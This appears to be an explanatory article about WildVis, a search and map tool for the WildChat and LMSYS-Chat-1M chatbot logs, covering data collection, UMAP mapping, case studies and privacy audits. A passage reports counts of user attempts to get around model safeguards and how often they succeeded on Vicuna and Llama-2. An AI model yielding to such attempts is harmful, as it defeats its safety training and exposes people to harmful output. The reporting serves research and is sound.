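# WildVis: a tool for searching and mapping a million real chatbot conversations

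## What WildVis is and which conversations it opens

WildVis is a free web tool for searching and browsing large public collections of real conversations between people and chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its two main parts are a search page, which returns the conversations that match a set of filters, and a map page, which shows conversations as dots on a plane, with similar conversations close together. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe the tool's design and some uses for it in *WildVis*. They posted the paper as a preprint in September 2024 and presented it that November at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing. The code is open source.

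Companies that run chatbots keep most of their conversation logs private. A log contains the text of an exchange between a user and a chatbot, along with data such as the time, the model and the language. Two research groups collected their own logs by offering free chatbots, then published the conversations. Their collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, hold about a million conversations each, far too many to read. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets, has a general viewer for such files, but it displays a conversation as structured code in a table, which Deng and colleagues found cumbersome.

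### A sample search

One query in the paper retrieves English-language conversations that contain a keyword about elections, have more than two turns and come from users in Florida. A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it. Only the keyword applies to a conversation's text. The language and state are metadata, which is data stored about the conversation. A conversation must meet every condition to appear in the results. One result is a short exchange about how another country elects its president.

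The same query also limits results to a single version of GPT-4. It excludes conversations that automatic classifiers flagged as toxic, a label that covers sexual, hateful, violent and similar content. It also excludes conversations in which personally identifiable information (PII), such as names or phone numbers, was redacted (removed or masked) before release.

The example leaves the filter for the hashed IP address empty. A hashed IP address is a code that replaces a user's internet address. The same address always produces the same code, so the code still links conversations from one address without showing the address itself. Clicking a code in any search results brings up every other conversation from that address.

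### Who built it

Six researchers wrote the WildVis paper: Yuntian Deng at the University of Waterloo, Wenting Zhao and Claire Cardie at Cornell University, Jack Hessel at the company Samaya AI, Xiang Ren at the University of Southern California, and Yejin Choi at the University of Washington and the chip maker Nvidia. Deng and Choi did most of their work on it while at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle.

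The same six people had collected WildChat, and WildVis began as a way to explore it. A preliminary version had only the search page and covered only WildChat. In July and August 2024 it received over 18,000 visits from 962 internet addresses, or about 19 per address. This suggests repeated use by a fairly small group, though the traffic figures don't distinguish researchers from curious visitors. The version in the paper added the map and the second collection.

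### WildChat

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered the conversations for *WildChat* by putting two chatbots on Hugging Face, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and one on GPT-4, and paying for visitors' use of them. Visitors needed no account. In return for free access, they agreed to let the researchers collect and publish their chats.

Users agreed in two steps. The first screen listed what the researchers would collect (the user's messages, the chatbot's replies and technical details of the device and connection) and what they might use it for. It also said that they might publish the data, share it with third parties and keep it for as long as necessary. A one-sentence pop-up then asked users to confirm that the data "may be published or shared". The chatbot opened only after this second click. This is more explicit than the terms of use on most websites. However, Gupta, Antoniak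 and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, a study of story-writing in the same logs, question how many users read the agreement or understood what it implied.

The researchers collected the original dataset from April 9, 2023 to the end of April 2024. The server recorded 2,713,695 separate turns, which the researchers then joined into conversations. They matched turns by the earlier text of the conversation, the IP address and the request headers, which are technical details a browser sends with each message. Some users' IP addresses changed mid-conversation, so the researchers relaxed the address condition where necessary. This gave 1,054,528 conversations. They held back 14,743 for a benchmark, a standard test for language models, and released the other 1,039,785, which came from 204,736 IP addresses.

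About 41% of the conversations have more than one turn, and 3.7% have more than ten. Roughly 24% are with GPT-4. None of those date from July to October 2023, when the researchers suspended the GPT-4 chatbot for lack of budget, so a search for GPT-4 conversations in that period should return no results. English makes up 53% of the turns, Chinese 13% and Russian 12%.

The metadata are unusually rich for a public dataset. Each conversation comes with its time, model and language, the hashed IP address, the country and state inferred from that address, and the browser version and preferred languages from the request headers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that others could use the hashed addresses and headers to link conversations from the same user, though they don't supply such links themselves. Before release they ran software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details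 in ten languages, but some remained. According to *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), another study of stories in WildChat, the creators also redact data when a user asks them to.

### LMSYS-Chat-1M

The second collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, and partner universities. It contains a million conversations collected from the group's website between April and August 2023. The site started as a demonstration of Vicuna, the group's own openly available model. Visitors could chat with a single model, pick two models to compare, or use Chatbot Arena, where they put one question to two anonymous models and compared the answers.

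As with WildChat, the site was free and required no registration, but its consent procedure was less thorough. Users accepted terms of use that allowed the release of their conversations, and Zheng and colleagues don't mention asking them to confirm publication separately.

The collection covers 25 models and 210,479 addresses. Its conversations are very unevenly distributed across models because Vicuna was the default. Vicuna-13B accounts for 490,712 conversations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 together have fewer than 15,000. Researchers will therefore find little here about how people use ChatGPT. In WildChat, they can compare only OpenAI's models.

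The larger difference for WildVis is in the metadata. Each LMSYS-Chat-1M record contains a conversation number, the model's name, the text, a language label and the output of OpenAI's moderation service, a classifier for harmful content. It doesn't include a time, a location or an IP address, hashed or not. The filters for country, state and hashed IP address therefore can't find LMSYS conversations, and the Florida search can return only WildChat conversations. Users also can't use WildVis to gather all the conversations of one LMSYS user. Searches by keyword, language, model or number of turns work on both collections, and so does the map, which needs only the text of the user's first message.

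Even a field that both collections have can differ in meaning. WildChat counts a conversation as toxic if either OpenAI's moderation service or Detoxify, an open-source classifier, flags any turn. LMSYS-Chat-1M uses only the OpenAI service. The toxicity filter therefore applies a broader definition to WildChat, which can skew comparisons of toxic conversations between the two collections.

### Who is over-represented

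Neither collection is a representative sample of chatbot users. WildChat's chatbots were hosted on a website for people who work with AI models, and Ai2 describes the users on its dataset page as mainly developers and others connected to the IT sector. Links to the chatbots also circulated on several Reddit forums, so members of those forums may be over-represented. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the lack of registration also attracted people with requests they would not make under their own name.

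Gupta and colleagues add other possible groups, such as people with low incomes and people in countries without access to ChatGPT. User locations are consistent with the second group. Russia, China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, make up about 30% of WildChat by IP address, compared with 22% for the United States.

A comparison with a mainstream product gives firmer evidence. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compares a later and larger release of WildChat with the logs of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people who used Copilot on ten days or fewer, programming made up 5.1% of conversations and creative writing 3.5%. Among equally infrequent WildChat users, the shares were 14.5% and 21.6%. The paper also compares the whole mix of purposes, using a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance between WildChat and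 Copilot was 0.34 for Copilot's least active users and 0.26 for its most active ones. WildChat's mix is therefore closest to that of heavy Copilot users, but still quite different from it.

A few very active people can also dominate a topic. Gupta and colleagues classified 34% of the English conversations in the original WildChat as requests for fiction. When they counted only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%. A search tool that returns conversations shows how common a topic is among conversations, but not how common it is among users.

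Users are hard to count because a hashed IP address doesn't reliably identify one person. People in a household or an office may share one address, and someone who chats at home and in a library appears under two. Gupta and colleagues merged addresses from the same state that had sent very similar messages, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users.

Zheng and colleagues point out that the typical user in LMSYS-Chat-1M is a hobbyist or researcher who wants to try the latest models. Their site published model rankings and turned comparison into a game to keep visitors interested. People testing a model may well ask different things from people who need an answer. Zheng and colleagues also found clusters of near-identical messages that scripts had probably submitted in batches, and they deliberately left these in the dataset.

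### The newer WildChat-4.8M

The WildChat chatbots kept running after the first release, and in 2025 Ai2 published a much larger edition, WildChat-4.8M. It extends to July 2025 and adds conversations with newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and o1 (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, *Worth the Wait?*, 2026). The open version omits the 1.54 million conversations flagged as toxic in the full version, which leaves 3,199,860, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026).

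The same paper found that about 331,000 of the conversations were duplicates and another 759,000 were already in the earlier WildChat, which leaves only 2.1 million new ones. Hicke and Tomlinson also searched for long openings that recur word for word in at least a hundred conversations, a sign that a program was giving the chatbot one item after another to translate or process. Conversations with these openings make up 39% of the dataset, with huge spikes after September 2024, and they excluded everything from that month onward from their main analysis.

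The spikes affect the number of addresses too. The new edition has only three times as many conversations as the original, but *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) reports 1.8 million users for it, about nine times as many. That does not mean nine times as many people took part.

The documented version of WildVis does not include this material. Its design lets others add datasets, but the setup instructions reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry, *WildVisualizer*, list indexing scripts only for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. With those two collections, the most recent conversation a user can find dates from the end of April 2024, before the release of GPT-4o.

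## How the search and the map work, and how fast they are

### From a query to a page of results

When a user submits a query in WildVis, the browser sends it to a server program written with Flask, a Python framework for web applications. The server turns the query's filters into a request to Elasticsearch, a search engine, which finds the matching conversations. The browser then displays them.

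The search is fast because Deng and colleagues built a search index for each collection in advance. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists the conversations that contain each word or piece of metadata, so Elasticsearch doesn't have to read through the conversations for each query. For a query with a keyword, a language and a country, Elasticsearch can look up the conversations that match each condition and keep those that meet all three.

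The paper reports ten filters but lists only seven groups: hashed IP address, location, language, toxicity flag, PII redaction, minimum number of turns, and model. Adding the keyword and counting country and state separately makes nine, and the paper doesn't name the tenth.

A keyword search finds only conversations that contain the given word or phrase, so it misses those that use a synonym instead. The map partly makes up for this because it arranges conversations by meaning.

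Results appear in a table of up to 30 conversations per page, each with its number, time, location, hashed IP address and model. Clicking any metadata value starts a search for it. The active filters appear above the table, and users can remove each one with a click. Clicking the conversation number opens a page with the full text and all the metadata, which users can also click to search.

To limit the load on the server, a search retrieves at most 10,000 matches. This doesn't affect rare words, but a word that occurs in 1% of the roughly two million conversations has about 20,000 matches. The user can reach only half of them, so paging through the results won't give an accurate count.

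### From a conversation to a point

To place conversations on the map by meaning, Deng and colleagues first turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They use OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model and embed only the user's first message. Embedding the whole conversation gave less intuitive clusters in preliminary experiments, though the paper gives no figures for this.

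The map places each conversation by its opening message and ignores any later turns, so a conversation that opens with a greeting and moves on to a legal problem will probably sit among the greetings.

An embedding contains too many numbers to plot, so WildVis reduces each one to two coordinates using parametric UMAP, a method that trains a neural network to place embeddings on a plane while keeping neighbours close. When Deng and colleagues trained one network on all the conversations, some clusters reflected language more than topic, with Spanish, Arabic, Chinese and Russian each forming their own. The researchers therefore also trained a separate network for each language. When a user switches language, WildVis loads only the conversations in that language and the matching network. Positions on maps for different languages are not comparable, because each network learned its own layout.

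According to the setup instructions in Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry, the networks learn from a sample of conversations. The instructions also require a modified version of the UMAP software, because the standard version had a bug that affected large datasets.

### How UMAP arranges the points

*UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) introduced the underlying method, which links similar items in a network and then looks for a flat layout that preserves those links.

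Let d(i, j) be the distance between the embeddings of conversations i and j. For each conversation i, UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours (15 by default) and gives each one a weight:

wᵢⱼ = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so that neighbour always has a weight of 1. σᵢ determines how quickly the other neighbours' weights fall with distance. UMAP sets σᵢ separately for each conversation so that the k weights add up to log₂ k, or about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. A conversation in a sparse region therefore has the same total weight as one in a crowded region, even though its neighbours are much further away.

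The weight from i to j can differ from the weight from j to i, so UMAP combines them:

pᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ − wᵢⱼwⱼᵢ

If each weight is the probability of a link in one direction, pᵢⱼ is the probability of a link in at least one direction. For example, weights of 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.9. A pair gets zero if neither is among the other's nearest neighbours.

On the plane, UMAP measures similarity with a different formula, where Dᵢⱼ is the distance between two points:

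qᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a·Dᵢⱼ^(2b))

The constants a and b depend on how tightly the user wants points to pack together. The similarity is 1 when two points coincide and approaches zero as they move apart. UMAP then tries to make the similarities on the plane match the original links, by minimising a cross-entropy loss summed over all pairs:

C = Σ [pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ) + (1 − pᵢⱼ) log((1 − pᵢⱼ) / (1 − qᵢⱼ))]

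The first term is large when linked conversations lie far apart and the second when unlinked ones lie close together, so reducing them pulls linked conversations together and pushes unlinked ones apart. Working through every pair would take too long, so UMAP goes through the linked pairs and, for each, picks a few random points to push away.

### Why WildVis needs a learned projection

Ordinary UMAP adjusts the coordinates of the points directly. *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning* (Sainburg, McInnes and Gentner, 2020) introduced parametric UMAP, which minimises the same loss by adjusting a neural network that takes an embedding and returns two coordinates. Once trained, the network can place a new conversation in a single pass without moving the existing points. WildVis needs this because most conversations that match a user's query are not already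 on the map.

Deng and colleagues considered t-SNE, an older and very popular method for such maps, but rejected it because the standard version finds coordinates for a fixed set of items and learns no rule for placing new ones. Its formula for similarity on the plane also divides each pair's value by a sum over all pairs, which makes it awkward to train a network on small batches of data. Sainburg and colleagues point out that parametric versions of t-SNE exist, so Deng and colleagues' objection applies to the standard version. One parametric version splits the data into large batches and treats each separately, which loses the relationships between batches.

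Sainburg and colleagues found that parametric UMAP placed new items several orders of magnitude faster than ordinary UMAP or t-SNE. Its maps were about as good as those of ordinary UMAP, though t-SNE preserved local neighbourhoods slightly better. They tested the methods on images, birdsong and gene activity in cells, so the results may not hold exactly for embeddings of chatbot messages.

A trained network also assigns a position to text unlike anything it has seen. Wootton, Bromley and Setlur (2026) use parametric UMAP in *Ptolemy* to map the steps of a data analysis, and warn that it may place unusual new items less accurately. In WildVis, this could affect the unusual conversations a researcher is looking for.

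### Which distances to trust

Wootton and colleagues trust near neighbours and cluster membership on such a map, because the method is built to preserve them. They treat a large distance as only a weak sign that two items are unrelated. Twice the distance between points also doesn't mean twice the difference between the items.

This is because UMAP's loss function changes little with distance once unlinked points are moderately far apart. For an unlinked pair, the loss is about 2.3 when the similarity on the plane is 0.9, and about 0.1 when it is 0.1. Moving the points further apart, until the similarity is 0.01, reduces the loss by only about another 0.1.

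Gaps between clusters can also mislead. *EmbedOR* (2025) tested UMAP on images of handwritten digits and found that it widely separated 1s from 4s and 7s, although these digits can look alike. Coenen and Pearce explain in *Understanding UMAP* that the size of a cluster means little, because UMAP measures distance on a local scale around each point. So a tight group of near-identical requests and a loose group of varied ones can take up similar areas.

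The map's axes have no meaning, and some clusters may not be real. McInnes and colleagues warn that UMAP can find structure in noise, much as people see constellations among the stars, and advise particular care with fewer than 500 items. Switching to t-SNE would not remove the problem. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that any well-clustered t-SNE plot could also have come from data with almost no separation between clusters.

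A user who spots an interesting cluster in WildVis should read some of its conversations before drawing conclusions. Hovering over a point shows a preview, and clicking it opens the conversation.

### What appears on the map

The map shows a random sample of 1,500 conversations from each collection, or about 0.15%. Deng and colleagues set this limit because drawing many points strains a browser, especially on a phone, and because overlapping points are hard to read. They computed the coordinates in advance and stored them in a compressed file of about 1 MB, which the browser downloads on the first visit.

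Because the sample is so small, an empty area on the map doesn't mean that nobody had such a conversation. A topic that makes up one conversation in 10,000 would probably have no point on the map.

Users can still search the full collections from the map page. WildVis first searches a small index of the displayed conversations. If it finds at least 100 matches, it colours them red and stops. Otherwise it searches the full index, retrieves up to 100 matches, computes their positions and adds them to the map. It stores all computed coordinates in a database so that later queries can reuse them. Users can raise the threshold from 100 to as much as 1,000.

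This rule has an odd effect on what a user sees. Suppose the map shows 3,000 points drawn from two million conversations, and a word is equally common in both collections. The expected results at the default threshold are:

| Share of conversations with the word | Matches among the 3,000 points | Matches in the full collections | Fallback? | Matches shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 300 | about 200,000 | No | about 300 |
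| 1% | about 30 | about 20,000 | Yes | at most 100 |
| 0.1% | about 3 | about 2,000 | Yes | at most 100 |
| 0.01% | 0 or 1 | about 200 | Yes | at most 100 |

The last three words differ a hundredfold in frequency but can produce the same number of red points, so that number is a poor guide to how common something is. The spread of the points across the map may also mislead, because the paper doesn't explain how WildVis picks 100 matches out of 20,000, and the selection may not be random. Deng and colleagues describe the tool as mainly for exploration rather than final quantitative analysis. Downloading the data and counting the matching conversations is a better way to find out how common a topic is.

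### The timing test

Deng and colleagues timed ten random keyword queries. The search page averaged 0.47 seconds per query, and the map page 0.43 seconds. They also timed a plain loop that checked the conversations one by one using Hugging Face's Datasets library. It took 1,148.89 seconds, or about 19 minutes, so the search page was roughly 2,400 times faster.

This shows that WildVis responds quickly enough for someone to try one search after another. It doesn't show that WildVis is faster than other well-built search tools, because almost any index would be much faster than a loop that rereads everything. A database with its own text index would have been a stronger baseline. The comparison also leaves out the time needed to build the index, though this only has to be done once.

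The figure for the map is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many of the ten queries triggered the fallback, or whether their coordinates were already stored. A query that matches enough displayed points needs no new coordinates, while one that triggers the fallback may need up to 100 new embeddings. The paper also includes no tests of queries with several filters, or of many people using the site at once.

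Deng and colleagues also didn't run a user study, so it isn't known whether the map helps researchers find things they would have missed with the search page alone. The closest evidence comes from Wootton and colleagues, who had 12 people analyse data with a similar map, a plain grid and a tree-shaped list. All 12 ranked the map first for seeing which areas they had already covered, but some struggled to interpret it, and one found it hard to tell why points were apart. The participants were exploring possible analyses of a dataset, not other people's conversations, so this is only weak support for WildVis.

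### Other tools for exploring conversations

The Hugging Face viewer offers basic search and statistics. ConvoKit is a software framework for analysing dialogue, and suits researchers who already know what they want to measure. WIMBD, short for "What's in My Big Data?", searches and compares large text collections and counts how often word sequences occur. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it can handle larger datasets than WildVis, though it lacks a map. WIMBD is probably the better choice for questions about frequency.

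Other map tools display far more points than WildVis, which limits each collection to 1,500. *WizMap* draws millions in the browser without a dedicated server, and summarises the embeddings at several levels of detail. The WildVis limit is therefore a design choice, and a later version could raise it.

*Conversational DNA* (Lin, 2025; revised 2026) presents a more recent tool that arranges conversations by their structure. It maps 151,489 excerpts from eight collections, including part of WildChat, using 19 features, such as who takes part, how long the messages are and which earlier message each one answers. Two excerpts about unrelated subjects can therefore lie side by side if the exchanges unfold in a similar way. WildVis can't show this similarity because it maps only the opening message. Lin warns that the newer map can separate collections merely because some have more detailed labels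 than others. Neither tool has had a user study yet.

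## What the case studies show about chatbot use and misuse

Deng and colleagues used WildVis to look at conversation topics, individual users and cases of misuse. They present the results as exploratory examples, not final measurements, and most are based on a single search or a look at the map.

### Topics on the map

The map of English conversations has four broad regions: coding, help with writing, stories and mathematics. Deng and colleagues located each region by searching for one common word or phrase, such as the name of a programming language, and looking at where the matches, shown as red points, gathered. They did not count the conversations in each region.

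They consider the result consistent with an analysis of WildChat by two Washington Post reporters, Jeremy Merrill and Rachel Lerman. The programmer Simon Willison gives the newspaper's figures in *What do people really ask chatbots?* In a random sample of 458 queries, 21% were creative writing and role-play, 18% homework help, 17% search and other inquiries, 15% work or business, and 7% coding. These categories match the map only loosely. The newspaper's list has no separate category for mathematics, though some of it probably falls under homework, and the map has no separate region for search. Coding looks like one of four main uses on the map but makes up only 7% of the sample.

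The map also colours the two collections differently, so users can compare them. WildChat has more creative writing and a separate cluster of requests for prompts to use in the image generator Midjourney. LMSYS-Chat-1M has separate clusters about chemistry.

A cluster of Midjourney prompts doesn't necessarily reflect widespread interest, because copies of one template land almost on top of each other on the map. Hicke and Tomlinson found one long Midjourney template, word for word, at the start of 145,547 conversations in WildChat-4.8M, or 4.55% of that edition. Unlike the other nine most common templates, it doesn't appear mainly in the traffic spikes after September 2024, so it may well account for much of the cluster in the older data too.

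The chemistry clusters could have a similar origin. Zheng and colleagues sorted a sample of English LMSYS messages into 20 topics and found near-identical messages in two of them, which they suspect came from scripts. Since LMSYS-Chat-1M doesn't identify users, it is hard to check whether the chemistry questions came from many people or a few scripts.

In WildChat, researchers can group conversations by hashed IP address. Deng and colleagues mapped all the conversations from one address and found two main clusters, coding and writing emails. They describe this as one user's pattern, but it could equally come from two people sharing a connection.

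### Three searches for misuse and disclosure

Two of the searches started from published studies. Deng and colleagues searched for a phrase that a study of journalists had quoted from WildChat and got one result. Clicking its hashed IP address brought up 15 conversations, which they identify as the ones the study had analysed for this user. They also searched for a phrase from *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), a study of personal disclosures, and again found the one conversation it came from.

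Finding these conversations again with WildVis tests retrieval, though Deng and colleagues describe it as reproducing the studies. Researchers had already quoted the conversations from WildChat, so finding them there is expected and adds no evidence about what the journalist did with the chatbot's text. To confirm the journalism findings independently, researchers would have to repeat both the selection of conversations and the comparison with published articles. The teams also overlap. Yejin Choi co-wrote both WildVis and *Trust No Bot*, and Yuntian Deng is thanked in the journalism study for his advice.

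Deng and colleagues found a new case in their third search, which combined a keyword about visas with the filter for redacted PII. Several results came from the same address, and other conversations from that address suggested that the user worked for an immigration services firm and had pasted in sensitive details about clients. Only the user had agreed to let the conversations be published.

This is the best example of what WildVis adds, because it took only a few clicks to get from a vague suspicion to a specific case. But the evidence is weaker than in the journalism study, because Deng and colleagues inferred the user's job from the conversations alone and report no outside check. They therefore say only that the user "appears to be" connected to such a firm.

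### How the journalism study worked

Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking News*, used an earlier release of WildChat with about 650,000 conversations. To find sensitive disclosures, they ran software that detects personally identifiable information and kept conversations containing at least four types of it, which left about 5,000 turns. While reading these, they found people writing articles for two local news outlets, which the paper calls Agency A and Agency B. They then searched all 650,000 conversations for place names linked to the outlets and reviewed the results by hand.

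To verify that the users were journalists, the researchers looked on the outlets' websites for articles that closely resembled the chatbot's text. They found the following:

| | Agency A | Agency B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 62 | 16 | 78 |
| Turns | 107 | 41 | 148 |
| Matched published articles | 79 | 32 | 111 |

The user whom WildVis traced wrote for Agency B. WildVis reports 15 conversations, while the table, which comes from the revised version of the study, lists 16. The counts may differ because WildVis covers one address and the table covers the whole agency, which may have used more than one address. The count may also have changed when Brigham and colleagues revised their paper.

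Users asked for an article in 123 of the 148 turns, a headline in 19 and edits to a draft in 6. They supplied 182 pieces of source material, such as press releases, interview transcripts and their own drafts. Articles from other news outlets made up 18% of these, and another 9% were possibly private conversations. One user told the chatbot to hide that the information came from another outlet's article. The true share of articles from other outlets could be higher than 18%, because Brigham and colleagues counted material as external only if they found the same wording online.

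They then measured how much of each chatbot draft survived in the published article, using a score called ROUGE-L recall:

R = (length of the longest common subsequence) / (length of the draft)

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Suppose the draft reads "The council approved the new budget on Monday" and the published version reads "On Monday the council approved the budget". The longest shared series is "the council approved the budget", which has five words. The draft has eight, so the score is 5/8, or about 0.63.

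The median score in the study was 0.62. Brigham and colleagues take this as a sign of limited editing, and note that researchers studying privacy and policy texts treat 0.5 as high. The quick publication is also consistent with limited editing. Of Agency A's 79 articles, 48 appeared the day after the conversation, and 19 of Agency B's 32 appeared the same day.

The score measures how much of the draft the journalist kept, not how much of the article the chatbot wrote. If a journalist kept the whole draft and added ten paragraphs of original reporting, the score would still be 1. It also doesn't show whether anyone checked the facts, since a careful editor could verify every claim and leave the wording alone. The direct evidence of copied source material is stronger than the evidence of careless editing.

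Brigham and colleagues also ran GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on 585 randomly chosen articles from each outlet, published between January 2020 and April 2024. More articles received high scores after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which suggests the outlets used chatbots well beyond the conversations in WildChat. The paper acknowledges that such detectors make mistakes, but a constant error rate would not explain the rise.

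These findings don't show how common the practice is among journalists. The study covers two outlets that happened to be in the data, and further searches of WildChat for journalistic work found no others.

### Could browsing have found the journalists?

The 78 conversations make up 0.012% of the release that Brigham and colleagues used. If 1,500 random WildChat conversations appear on the map, the expected number of these among them is

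1,500 × 78 / 650,000 = 0.18

The probability that the map contains no article requests is (1 − 78/650,000)¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 84%. The map would need about 25,000 points to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, a single article request would be easy to overlook among thousands of other writing tasks.

The search page would have been more useful, but mainly for the second step. Once Brigham and colleagues knew of the two outlets, they could have used WildVis to find more conversations by place name within seconds. They needed a PII detector and a lot of reading to discover the outlets. The redaction filter in WildVis is a rough substitute for the detector, since it can select conversations with redacted details but can't limit the results to those with four or more types.

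Keyword searches can also give a misleading picture of common topics. Gupta and colleagues searched the English part of WildChat for four words associated with fiction and found 200,334 conversations, or 35%. This is close to their main figure of 34%, which came from a language model that labelled conversations based on their opening exchanges, but the two sets overlapped by only about half. The keyword search picked up unrelated conversations, such as requests for computer scripts, and missed stories that didn't contain any of the four words. The model's labels were much more reliable. In a hand-labelled sample of 300 conversations, 97% of those it labelled as fiction were fiction, and it identified 94% of the fiction.

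### Heavy users and shared addresses

A second study supports the finding that a few heavy users inflate the share of fiction in WildChat. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-4 sort two samples of the conversations by task. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations, story generation was the most common task. In a sample of 5,000 with only one conversation per hashed IP address, story generation ranked fifth, behind explanation, information retrieval, code generation and text editing. The second sample also left out very short conversations and those with the same opening characters, so the limit of one conversation per address may not explain the whole difference.

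Gupta and colleagues estimate that 2% of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Some requested slight variations of the same story for months. The story region on the WildVis map therefore reflects the habits of a small group more than what most visitors wanted.

Counting only one conversation per address only partly solves the problem, because an address doesn't always correspond to one person. In WildChat-4.8M, Hicke and Tomlinson looked for addresses that several people probably shared, and removed any associated with more than three countries, states or languages, or with more than 161 conversations. They removed only 3,099 addresses, but these accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the edition. Some may have belonged to a single very active person or a script, since either could exceed 161 conversations as easily as a busy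 office.

Some WildVis case studies rely on clicking an address to find related conversations, but several people may share an address. The 15 journalism conversations could come from several people in one newsroom, and the immigration conversations from several employees. In both cases, the address is better evidence of a workplace than of an individual. Clicking it may also miss conversations that the same person had from home.

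### What the toxicity flag measures

The toxicity filter can help find misuse, but the results depend heavily on the classifier. According to Zhao and colleagues, at least one of WildChat's two classifiers flagged 10.46% of user turns, while both flagged only 3.73%, so the classifiers disagreed on nearly two thirds of the flagged turns. When the researchers checked such cases by hand, most of the flags were correct. Each classifier evidently misses many toxic turns that the other flags, so counting only the turns that both flag would leave out many real cases.

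The rate rises again when whole conversations are counted, because one toxic turn is enough to flag a conversation. By this measure, 17% of English WildChat conversations are toxic. The figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M is 5%, but that dataset defines toxicity more narrowly and uses a single classifier, which Zheng and colleagues found had missed many potentially harmful conversations.

Toxicity is also different from misuse. Gupta and colleagues classified 67,744 of the 94,870 flagged English WildChat conversations, or 71%, as requests for fiction. Someone who filters for toxic conversations will mostly find stories, many of them erotic. The filter is not designed to find a journalist who rewrites a competitor's article or an employee who pastes in client files, since neither has to involve sexual, hateful or violent text.

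The flags are more informative when researchers compare users' messages with the replies. Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation as an attempt to get around a model's safeguards if it contained a flagged user message, and as a success if it contained a flagged reply. Vicuna-13B had 15,925 attempts and 13,463 successes, while Llama-2-13B-chat had 831 attempts and 53 successes. Users and requests differed between the models, but a difference this large probably reflects Llama 2's safety training.

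This kind of work on newer conversations requires the restricted edition, *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, because the open edition omits flagged conversations. Applicants must give a specific reason for wanting the data.

### Labelling a large random sample

A more systematic approach is to label every conversation in a random sample. Potts and Sudhof (2026) did this with 100,000 English WildChat conversations in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* to find out how often the chatbot fails its users. They first excluded immediate refusals, explicit content and attempts to get around safeguards, so their results concern ordinary use.

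To label the conversations, three AI models first read each one and marked specific signals, such as a user expressing frustration or a chatbot acknowledging a correction. Claude Opus 4.6 then received a short report of these signals, without the conversation, and decided whether a failure had occurred and whether the user had shown any sign of it.

It found a failure in 63% of the conversations. Of these failures, 79% were invisible (the user gave no overt sign of a problem), 12% were visible and 9% were mixed. In common types of invisible failure, the user left, the chatbot answered a different question from the one the user had in mind, or the user accepted a confident but wrong answer. A WildVis user who searched for complaints or corrections would miss most of these conversations, because they contain neither.

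The 79% figure partly reflects how short the conversations are. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message, so they had no later turn to complain in. Among conversations with several turns, the invisible share falls to 50%.

The overall failure rate is less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same label to 94% of 10,000 test conversations, but both worked from the same report of signals, which makes agreement easier. When they read the conversations directly, they agreed on 86%. People may agree even less. Hicke and Tomlinson each judged whether the chatbot had completed the user's task in 300 WildChat-4.8M conversations, and they gave the same answer for only 62%. Their AI classifier also gave more favorable results than Potts and Sudhof's. Among infrequent WildChat users, it judged between 62% and 94% of tasks complete, depending on the type of request. Both results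 can be true, since a chatbot may make a mistake and still finish the task, but the failure rate depends heavily on how failure is defined.

Potts and Sudhof also tested whether the problem was specific to older models. They had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the requests from 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because each conversation had only one user message.

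## What audits and experiments show about privacy

### What redaction left in WildChat

WildChat's creators redacted PII with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that relies largely on fixed rules. To check how much remained, Mireshghallah and colleagues ran the 5,000 English conversations that GPT-4 had sorted by task through Microsoft's Azure AI Language service, which looks for more than 20 kinds of PII. It detected PII in over 70% of the queries. The researchers also had GPT-4 label sensitive topics, such as health, drug use, sexual preferences and visa applications. Almost 15% of the queries mentioned a sensitive topic that doesn't count as PII.

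The 70% figure overstates how many real people the logs expose. Most of the detections are names of people and organisations, and the detector counts invented characters as well as real clients. Even a human reader often can't tell whether a character is real, because some users write stories about people they know. The detector also flagged some program code as web addresses.

The rarer detections are more worrying. Email, street and IP addresses were the least frequent types, but almost all were labeled correctly, and many belonged to real people. The researchers dropped passport numbers from their count because the detector made so many mistakes with them, but one it found was real. None of the supposed bank account numbers were genuine, but most were access tokens for online services, which can work like passwords. The audit doesn't estimate how many of the 5,000 conversations expose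 a real person.

Personally identifiable information also appeared in kinds of requests where a user might not expect it, including 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. People probably paste in a whole letter or file without removing the personal details.

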